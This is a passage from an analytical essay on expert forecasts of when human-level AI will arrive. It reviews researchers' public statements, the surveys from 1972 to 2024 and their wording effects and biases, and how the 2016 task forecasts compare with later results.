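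### What they have said since

Legg wrote in December 2025 that since 2009 he had publicly predicted a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and that he saw no reason to change this. By then he was distinguishing a minimal AGI, which could do the mental tasks that people can typically do, from a full AGI, which could match the achievements of exceptional people. Kurzweil also kept his own prediction of 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

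The sceptics have mostly remained sceptical, though their reasons have changed. LeCun said in March 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. In 2015 he had complained that machines could not learn without labelled examples, which language models can now largely do. He now objects that they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. At the end of 2025 he left Meta (formerly Facebook) to start a company pursuing a different approach. Each success may have revealed another real obstacle, or he may have underestimated what the earlier methods could do.

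Brooks argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because videos leave out the sense of touch. This continued his 2014 argument that a dangerous machine would need skilful hands, among other things. Ng complained in January 2026 that AGI had become a term of hype. To match what most people understand by the term, he proposed a test in which a machine has to do several days of remote work as well as a skilled person.

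The best-known change of mind was that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the open letter. He told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", but in August 2025 he thought a reasonable bet was between five and twenty years. Explaining the change in 2023, he said he had come to think that digital networks might be a better form of intelligence than biological ones. His reasons were that language models contained far more knowledge than any one person has, despite having many fewer connections than a brain, and that identical copies of a digital network could share whatever each of them learned, which people cannot do.

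Russell has always cared more about how to control AI than about when it will arrive. In 2015 he asked only for research, but in October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

### Reasons for caution

Statements like these are weak evidence about what researchers in general believed. Reporters look for people who are famous, confident and easy to quote, so someone who thought AGI might take anywhere from ten to two hundred years was less likely to make the news. Ng's remark about Mars appeared in many articles. Markoff (2016) wrote in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion, which may well have been true, but a few interviews cannot establish it.

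The people quoted also had something to gain. Ng and LeCun worked for companies that would have suffered from public fear or strict regulation, and Brooks sold robots that worked beside people. Early dates helped Kurzweil sell books and Goertzel seek funding, while Bostrom's institute studied the risks he described. Kurzweil also had a personal motive. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his interest in the future began with his father's early death, and he is certain that technology will bring his father back. None of this shows that anyone was insincere or wrong. Some had reason to favor early dates and others late ones, so we can't correct for their interests by moving every date in the same direction.

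Vague wording is a bigger problem because it makes the statements hard to compare. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* that people used "singularity" to mean several different things and were also unclear about what "artificial intelligence" meant. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his book for a similar reason. Brooks was discussing machines with intentions, Ng machines that turn evil, and Legg machines that could do what people do. Such distinctions are easily lost. In January 2015, Russell told a private meeting at Davos that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetimes. By his account, a newspaper reported within two hours that "sociopathic" robots could overrun the human race within a generation.

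## Surveys of expert opinion

Between 2005 and 2017, about a dozen people and teams surveyed researchers about strong AI, which gives a broader picture than newspaper quotations from a few prominent ones. Most of those who asked for dates got a median near the middle of the century, meaning that half the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one. However, the surveys covered different groups and different kinds of machine, and in one of the largest, a change of wording moved the median by fifty years.

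### Early polls

In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to celebrate fifty years since the summer workshop where AI began as a field. The audience took a multiple-choice vote on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41 per cent) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 23 expected it sooner. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report these figures, which they got from the organisers, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

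The phrase "every other aspect", which echoes the proposal for the original workshop, may explain some of the pessimism. A voter who agreed with Searle could have chosen "never" because he thought no program would understand anything, even if he expected machines to do every job. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser, who suggested that some people may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness, and that many of them were probably students. When the audience voted on whether we would ever understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, only 19 of 89 people (21 per cent) chose "never".

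People who were trying to build general intelligence were far more hopeful. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize.

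The respondents disagreed about which of these would come first. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought that better language processing might let a machine pass the school exam without making it as intelligent as a child. Davis also objected to school exams as tests for this reason.

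Most respondents thought that even $100 billion a year in extra funding would make little difference, and several thought it would slow the work down. (A typing error changed the sum to $1 billion on some forms.) Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, remarked that these people would have benefited from the money, so they were probably sincere. Their answers conflict with Ben Goertzel's own view that the date of human-level AI depended largely on effort. But the survey's 21 respondents, six of them PhD students, are too few to represent even AGI researchers, let alone AI as a whole.

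*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll taken that January at a conference on machine intelligence. The 35 respondents estimated when "human-level machine intelligence", a term they had to interpret for themselves, would arrive. Their median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled 60 people at an AGI conference in August 2011, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030.

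AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists several other polls. An online poll by Bruce Klein, an entrepreneur, drew 888 answers in 2007, with a median somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on AGI. They gave 2035 as the date for an even chance of a machine roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. In 2005 William Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on new technologies, few of whom worked in AI, when machines would be functionally equivalent to the brain. Their median answer was 2085.

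In the oldest poll on the list, from 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would have the intelligence of a human adult. Their median answer was about fifty years, a longer wait than most later groups predicted. This counts against the common belief that early AI researchers all expected quick success.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

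The best-known survey of the period is Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's, carried out between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a question that people with different theories of intelligence could all answer, so they avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated them with a particular camp.

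The questionnaire went to four groups. One had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of claims that progress would be easy. Another had attended two linked conferences on AGI and its risks, held in Oxford in December 2012. The others were the members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The questionnaire asked each person to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The choices ran from 2012 to 5000, plus "never".

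| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates are medians. The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was much later, 2081, because respondents could name a year thousands of years ahead but not one before 2012. If one person in a group of 163 changes her answer from 2040 to 5000, the mean rises by 18 years and the median hardly changes. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical respondent thought, although it does not show that a minority expected a very long wait.

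Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these figures. Two people answered "never" for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI, 7 (4.1 per cent) for a 50 per cent chance, and 28 (16.5 per cent) for a 90 per cent chance. Answering "never" for a 90 per cent chance means only that the respondent put the chance of HLMI ever existing below 90 per cent, so someone who put it at 80 per cent should have given that answer.

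Leaving these people out barely changes the median of 2040. Counting the 7 as later than any date moves the middle of the list from about the 82nd answer to the 85th. For the 90 per cent mark, the middle moves from about the 71st answer to the 85th, so the true median is probably later than 2075.

AGI conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies, or 42 per cent, and their median of 2040 was also the overall median. The medians of the other three groups lay between 2048 and 2050, so without the AGI participants the overall median would have been eight to ten years later. The median for the most-cited authors was 2050, though only 29 of them replied.

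AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be too optimistic. People who think a goal is within reach are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers had also thought more than most about what a general machine would need, so their earlier dates may partly reflect knowledge, though we can't tell from the survey how much.

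The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after HLMI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of HLMI. The median answer was 90 per cent among the AGI participants and 50 per cent among the most-cited authors. The AGI participants also put the probability of an "existential catastrophe" at 24 per cent on average, compared with 8 per cent for the most-cited authors.

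### Who refused, and what the others meant

Nearly seven in ten of the people Müller and Bostrom approached did not reply, and those who found the subject silly may have been especially likely to ignore the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus wrote back, "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." The invitation to the most-cited authors mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted some people and put off others.

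To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. One gave later dates than his group's median, and the other two gave earlier ones. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that people who refused expected HLMI later, but they acknowledged that the sample was tiny. It also left out the 25 people who still refused, who would be the most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

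The definition of HLMI was ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have made clear whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. A machine that could do hundreds of rare office jobs but could not cook, clean, drive or look after the sick might qualify under the first reading but not the second. One expert objected that he could not say what a "typical human" was. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so the comparison makes sense only with a typical surgeon.

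Some answers are also hard to reconcile. On a list of approaches that might contribute to HLMI, 17.8 per cent of respondents, or about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 7 people said that HLMI would never have a 50 per cent chance of existing. Unless they skipped the question about dates, more than twenty of those who ticked the box must also have given a year by which HLMI had a 50 per cent chance of existing. They may have misread the list or ticked the box in protest, and either would make the figures less exact than they look.

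Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions. The survey is good enough for that limited purpose, since it shows that four quite different groups, including one that leaned towards scepticism, contained many people who thought high-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the main American AI society, the AAAI, sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's description of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows (41 per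 cent) replied.

None of the 80 respondents chose "in the next 10 years". Six (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose "never". Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, in an article arguing that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He counted the last two groups, 92.5 per cent of the answers, as placing it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

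Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that these results were entirely consistent with the ones Bostrom had cited. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put an even chance of HLMI more than 25 years away. Superintelligence is harder to build than HLMI, so anyone who knew those results would have expected most Fellows to choose "more than 25 years". Russell had chosen that answer himself, despite his warnings about the risk. Etzioni had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, but Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to them put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or more.

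Dafoe and Russell were right about the dates, because Etzioni's poll could not show whether Müller and Bostrom's medians were too early. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 30 years and one who expected it in 500 would both have chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni also asked for a single answer without probabilities, so a Fellow who saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have chosen the same answer, despite having good reason to worry about that period.

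The surveys agree less on the share who said "never". It was 25 per cent in Etzioni's poll. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, it was 4.1 per cent for a 50 per cent probability and 16.5 per cent for a 90 per cent probability. The gap may exist because superintelligence is a more demanding goal, because senior researchers are more sceptical, or because some Fellows thought that people would choose not to build it. In a response that November, Etzioni agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data and said that he and his critics still differed on many details.

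### Grace and colleagues' survey of machine learning researchers

In May and June 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues ran a survey that avoided several of these problems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people could not decide whether to take part based on how they felt about general AI. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied.

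They also compared the public profiles of people who replied and people who did not. Those who did not reply had been in the field longer, 11.1 years on average compared with 8.6, and had more citations. This probably matters little, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates that respondents gave. But the two groups may still have differed in opinion for reasons unrelated to their careers.

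Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly. They said it would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them for it.

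Suppose a machine can do 900 out of 1,000 occupations as well as a competent person, but costs twice as much to run as a person's wages. It meets Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI because it can do most professions. Grace and colleagues' definition excludes it because it can't do 100 of the occupations, is only as good as a person at the rest, and is more expensive. A respondent who read both definitions carefully should give a later date for the stricter one.

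The main result was a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to get that person's probability that HLMI would exist by any particular year, then averaged the curves. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2061 at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, the average for that year is 50 per cent.

An average like this can differ from the typical opinion, especially for early dates. The averaged curve reached 10 per cent after 9 years, but among respondents who named a year for a 10 per cent chance, the median answer was 15 years. A minority who expect HLMI very soon can raise the average even if most people think an early arrival extremely unlikely.

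The aggregate date was 30 years away among researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away among those who had been undergraduates in North America. The reason for the difference is unknown, but both groups had published at the same conferences, so neither probably knew much more about current research than the other. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that more than half of the respondents believed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, but opinions varied so much that many of them must have been wrong.

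### Tasks, occupations and the order of the questions

Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of respondents about the "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. This would occur when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI.

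Respondents expected full automation much later than HLMI. In the aggregate forecast, full automation had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 122 years, compared with 45 for HLMI. Among respondents who named a year, the medians were 90 years for full automation and 40 for HLMI. Other respondents estimated the probability of each arriving within 20 years, and their median estimates were 0.01 per cent for full automation and 10 per cent for HLMI.

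The two groups of respondents were similar, so the difference must come from the questions. One likely cause is that the occupations version made people think about the hardest cases before they gave a date for all occupations. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when machines could do it. Someone who has just imagined automating the work of a priest or a prime minister will probably give a late date for all occupations.

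People who got the HLMI version did not have to think of any particular task. They may have pictured a single invention, a general-purpose machine that can do everything from the start, and estimated when it would be invented. A person thinking about occupations is more likely to picture engineers automating one job after another, and to estimate when they would finish the last one. Grace and colleagues did not test these explanations, so we don't know how much each contributed, or whether some people ignored the instructions and thought about laws, unions and customers.

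The occupations version made people think harder, but its answers are not necessarily better, because thinking about hard cases can also mislead. If a general-purpose machine is possible, the difficulty of automating each job separately is weak evidence of when it will arrive. Whichever version one prefers, the answers are inconsistent, because the median respondent gave AI research, a single occupation, 50 years, ten years more than HLMI itself.

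Asking for probabilities instead of years had a smaller effect. Half the people given each version of the question named the year by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within a certain number of years. The two methods should logically give the same results, but the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 40 years away, while the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was only 30 per cent. Earlier surveys had generally asked for years, so they probably got earlier dates than they would have by asking for probabilities. Grace and colleagues did not know which method was more accurate, so they used the average of the two.

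Around 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 10 per cent of the way or less. At 10 per cent every twenty years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years. Experts know more about the past of their own field than about the future of AI, so asking about the past makes sense. But the calculation depends on progress staying steady and on experts being able to judge what fraction of an unknown distance they have covered. Grace and colleagues asked similar questions, and at first glance the answers did not imply such long waits, though the team had not analysed them carefully.

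### Walsh's experts and newspaper readers

Toby Walsh suspected that the AGI researchers among Müller and Bostrom's respondents had made the results too optimistic. In January and February 2017 he ran a larger survey with the same question and definition of HLMI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) reports replies from 200 authors at two major AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The readers had followed a link at the end of an article about a poker program.

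The AI authors' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061, and the robotics experts' was 2065. The readers' median was 2039, more than twenty years earlier. That is almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's overall median, and Walsh pointed out that their respondents had answered more like his readers than like his experts.

The inclusion of AGI researchers accounts for only part of this difference. Without them, Müller and Bostrom's median would have been about 2049, still twelve years earlier than that of Walsh's AI authors. The rest may be due to the order of Walsh's questions. Before giving any dates, his respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. Grace and colleagues had found that people gave much later dates when they thought about occupations first, and the same may have happened here. Question order would not explain the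 gap between Walsh's experts and his readers, since both groups answered in the same order.

The readers had chosen to read an article about a machine's victory and then to answer questions about automation, and 85 per cent had a university degree, so they were not representative of the public. Walsh's results support the conclusion that people interested in AI news expected HLMI sooner than researchers did, but not that the public as a whole did. They also do not show that people who know more about AI expect HLMI later, because the AGI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had expected it earlier than the most-cited authors.

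Walsh's median years for a 90 per cent chance, 2109 for the AI authors and 2118 for the robotics experts, are less precise than they look, because the last year he offered was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". Any median later than 2100 depends on an assumption about which years people who chose "after 2100" had in mind. It is safer to say that more than half of each expert group chose "after 2100" or "never".

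Grace and colleagues cited Walsh's results in support of their own, describing his question as "almost identical" to theirs and noting that the medians were only a few years apart. But the two questions described machines of very different ability. Walsh had asked about most professions at the level of a typical human, while Grace and colleagues had asked about every task, done better and more cheaply. The dates may have been close because machine learning researchers were more optimistic than AI researchers in general, by just enough to offset the stricter definition. It seems more likely that many respondents paid little attention to the definition and simply said when they expected "human-level AI".

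### The surveys side by side

Where a row in the table below has three dates, they are the median years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. For the 2016 survey of machine learning authors, the table gives the plain medians of the answers from people who named years, since most other surveys used that method.

| Year | Who answered | What they forecast | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | Intelligence at adult human level | 67 | About 2022 |
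| 2005 | Contributors to technology reports | Machines functionally equivalent to the brain | 26 | 2085 |
| 2006 | Dartmouth anniversary audience | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | More than 50 years: 41%; never: 41% |
| 2007 | People who answered an online question | AI that surpasses human-level intelligence | 888 | Between 2030 and 2050 |
| 2009 | AGI conference participants | A machine that passes the Turing test | 21 | 2020, 2040, 2075 |
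| January 2011 | Machine intelligence conference participants | Human-level machine intelligence, not defined further | 35 (41%) | 2028, 2050, 2150 |
| August 2011 | AGI conference participants | AGI | 60 | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel's interviewees | Human level at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 37 | 2025, 2035, 2070 |
| About 2012 | Hanson's AI experts | Past progress towards human level in their own speciality | About 10 | Mostly 10% of the way or less in 20 years |
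| 2012–13 | Four groups, including AGI researchers and most-cited authors | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022, 2040, 2075 |
| March 2016 | AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | 80 of 193 (41%) | Within 25 years: 7.5%; later: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| May–June 2016 | Machine learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 352 of 1,634 (21%), both versions | 2031, 2056, 2116 |
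| May–June 2016 | Other respondents in the same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Included above | 2066, 2106, 2216 |
| 2017 | AI conference authors | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 200 | 2035, 2061, 2109 |
| 2017 | Robotics experts | The same | 101 | 2033, 2065, 2118 |
| 2017 | Readers of a news article | The same | 548 | 2026, 2039, 2060 |

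The table cannot show whether experts became more pessimistic between 2012 and 2017, when the median for an even chance went from 2040 to about 2060, because the respondents, the definitions and the order of the questions also changed. Greater pessimism would be surprising, since AlphaGo's victories and the rapid improvement of deep learning came in between. Detecting a change in opinion requires asking similar people the same question again, as Grace and colleagues' successors did in 2022 and 2023, getting medians of 2060 and 2047 respectively, according to AI Impacts.

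### What surveys can and cannot establish

Surveys can correct some mistaken impressions that quotations leave about expert opinion. Brooks's estimate of "centuries" and Kurzweil's estimate of 2029 were both unusual. Most respondents who gave dates thought human-level AI more likely than not to arrive eventually, and few were confident that it would come within ten years. The claim in 2015 that strong AI was nowhere near therefore had broad support if "near" meant within ten years, but much less if it meant within fifty.

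The surveys also show no consensus among experts that human-level AI was impossible. About 1 to 41 per cent of respondents answered "never", depending on the question. These figures have no bearing on whether the arguments of Searle, Penrose or Dreyfus are sound, because hardly anybody asked respondents for their reasons. Someone who answered "never" might have had a proof in mind or might only have been tired of exaggerated claims.

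It is much less clear that a median date predicts when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers know how current systems work, but long-range forecasting is a separate skill, and about a third of Grace and colleagues' respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would be developed. Grace and colleagues cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Grace and colleagues thought AI forecasts might be more accurate, because progress in many technologies has been fairly regular over long periods and the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one picked at random.

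Averaging forecasts helps when some are too early and others too late, but it does not correct errors that everybody shares. If most researchers in 2016 underestimated what larger networks could do, surveying a thousand more of them would have reduced the margin of error without correcting the underestimate. Nor could anyone check the respondents' record on this question, since no human-level machine had ever been built. Grace and colleagues also asked about many narrower tasks that respondents expected machines to master within ten years, and those forecasts could be checked later.

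The effects of wording are the strongest reason not to rely on exact dates. The machine learning researchers' median year for a 10 per cent chance was 2031 when asked about tasks and 2066 when asked about occupations. This gap suggests that many of them had no settled estimate and made one up when they read the question. The inconsistency matters most for early dates like these, because governments would need them to decide how soon to prepare.

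## The forecasts compared with what happened

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they could do very little of it, and sceptics have quoted the prediction ever since. People in 2015 who asked whether it was typical usually turned to a 2012 study.

### The record before 2015

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect them. Armstrong and Sotala sorted the predictions and reduced each to a single year so that they could compare them. They found that experts contradicted each other considerably, that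 both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

There were theoretical reasons to expect predictions of human-level AI to be poor. People become good at a kind of judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out.

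In May 2016, while researchers were answering her own survey, Katja Grace found that Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because of an error in constructing and reading a spreadsheet (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removed the evidence that experts knew no more than anyone else about when strong AI would arrive, but it did not show that they knew more.

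The error did not affect the finding that forecasts cluster 15 to 25 years ahead. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, but the evidence for a fixed distance is weak. If the distance were fixed, we would learn almost nothing from a twenty-year forecast, because people would make it whatever the state of research. AI Impacts examined the same data and found that six predictions from before 1980 probably gave systematically shorter timelines than later ones. It also found that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write an article about it, so the cluster may partly reflect who chose to speak.

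The database also counts Donald Michie's 1972 poll, with its median of about fifty years, as one prediction. If we counted its 67 respondents separately, they would make up about two-fifths of the data. The median wait also varied between later surveys, from about 28 years for Müller and Bostrom's respondents to 45 years in the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' age and the wait they predicted. This is evidence against another suspicion, that forecasters choose dates just early enough that they would live to benefit, because older people would then predict shorter waits.

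A reader in 2015 therefore had good reason to distrust any one person's date, but could not tell whether researchers as a group were too early or too late. Almost none of the dates from surveys had come due. (The median from Michie's poll fell in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, though few people would say that ChatGPT had the intelligence of a human adult.)

### Single tasks from the 2016 survey

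In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks, putting each one to a random group of at least 24 respondents. In the combined forecast, 20 of the tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. According to AI Impacts, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task that a machine has done is therefore feasible, but one that no machine has done may be feasible too, because those laboratories may not have tried it.

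The table covers nine of the tasks. Each forecast is the year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do the task, according to the combined answers.

| Task, in shortened form | Forecast | First well-documented success | Doubt about the original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | The program did not play in a tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | None | Robots have folded clothes, but slowly |
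| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | None | A strong program in 2019 did not use video |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023–24 | Nobody has tested every popular language |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | 2021 | The system had seen similar programs |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | It played 57 games, not all of them |
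| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2022–23 | The best evidence is not all about history |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 2034 | None | |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | The laboratory reported its own result |

AI achieved five of these tasks earlier than expected and translation at about the expected time. Two others are late. The Go task is still open, and its forecast date is eight years away.

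The poker program was Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. In 2019 it beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over about 10,000 hands. All the players started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas tournament players keep their winnings and leave when they lose everything. This difference matters, but Pluribus had mastered the harder part of the game.

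The essay task required a machine to answer a question such as how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. Later that year, Steffen Herbold and colleagues reported that teachers gave ChatGPT's argumentative essays higher marks than those of school pupils. The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these programs checked for copied text, which a language model mostly does not produce. Schools have since adopted programs meant to recognise machine writing, but the survey did not cover them.

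In the survey's Python task, a system receives a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, and then has to write a sorting program. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex could write such programs from English descriptions, but it had seen an enormous number of published programs and may have been recalling the method rather than working it out. The task's wording does not rule out recall, and later models also write programs for unpublished problems.

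For translation, the date depends on which texts we count. Microsoft researchers claimed in 2018 to have matched professional translators on Chinese news, but Samuel Läubli and colleagues found that raters preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents rather than single sentences. In 2024 Jianhao Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professionals in several kinds of text. The survey had set a lower standard, the level of a person who knows both languages but has no skill at translation.

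The biggest surprise was the Putnam, a contest for university students in which the median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human. The problems had been public for nearly a year, so the result is open to some doubt. But in December the company Axiom produced computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems of the 2025 contest, although some took longer than the time students were given.

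Respondents who gave probabilities in 2016 had put the chance of this within ten years at 5 per cent. One unlikely event is not enough to discredit a set of forecasts, because about one in twenty events given a 5 per cent chance should happen. But only three of the 32 tasks had ten-year estimates as low as 5 per cent. If those estimates had been right and the tasks independent, the chance that any of the three would become feasible within ten years was only about one in nine.

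The two late tasks both required machines to work from something like human perception. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft 2 in 2019, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players, but it received lists of units and positions from the game instead of a picture. Robots from several companies have folded laundry since 2024, usually much more slowly than a person. The Go task limits how much a machine may practise. The survey estimated that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 in his life. DeepMind's later, stronger Go programs still needed millions of games. Nobody needs a Go program that practises less, so the lack of a success is only weak evidence that such a program isn't feasible.

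Some of these verdicts depend on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. For the history essay, the median respondent who named a year expected an even chance after 7 years, in 2023, which was almost exactly right. The median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at only 25 per cent within ten years and 50 per cent within twenty. For Go, those who named years put the even chance at 8.5 years, which passed around the end of 2024, while the others gave a 25 per cent chance within twenty years. Combining the two groups gave 17.6 years, which is the source of the table's 2034 date. The Putnam forecast was far too late in both groups.

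Nine tasks are also too few to judge how reliable the whole set of forecasts was, especially since successes are better documented than failures. Even so, researchers seem to have underestimated progress in writing, programming and mathematics more than in physical work. In 2016 they were thinking of separate programs for separate tasks, and few foresaw that training one system to predict text would help with so many of them.

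### How the date for HLMI moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept the strict definition of HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results up to 2023. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

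| Answers from | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

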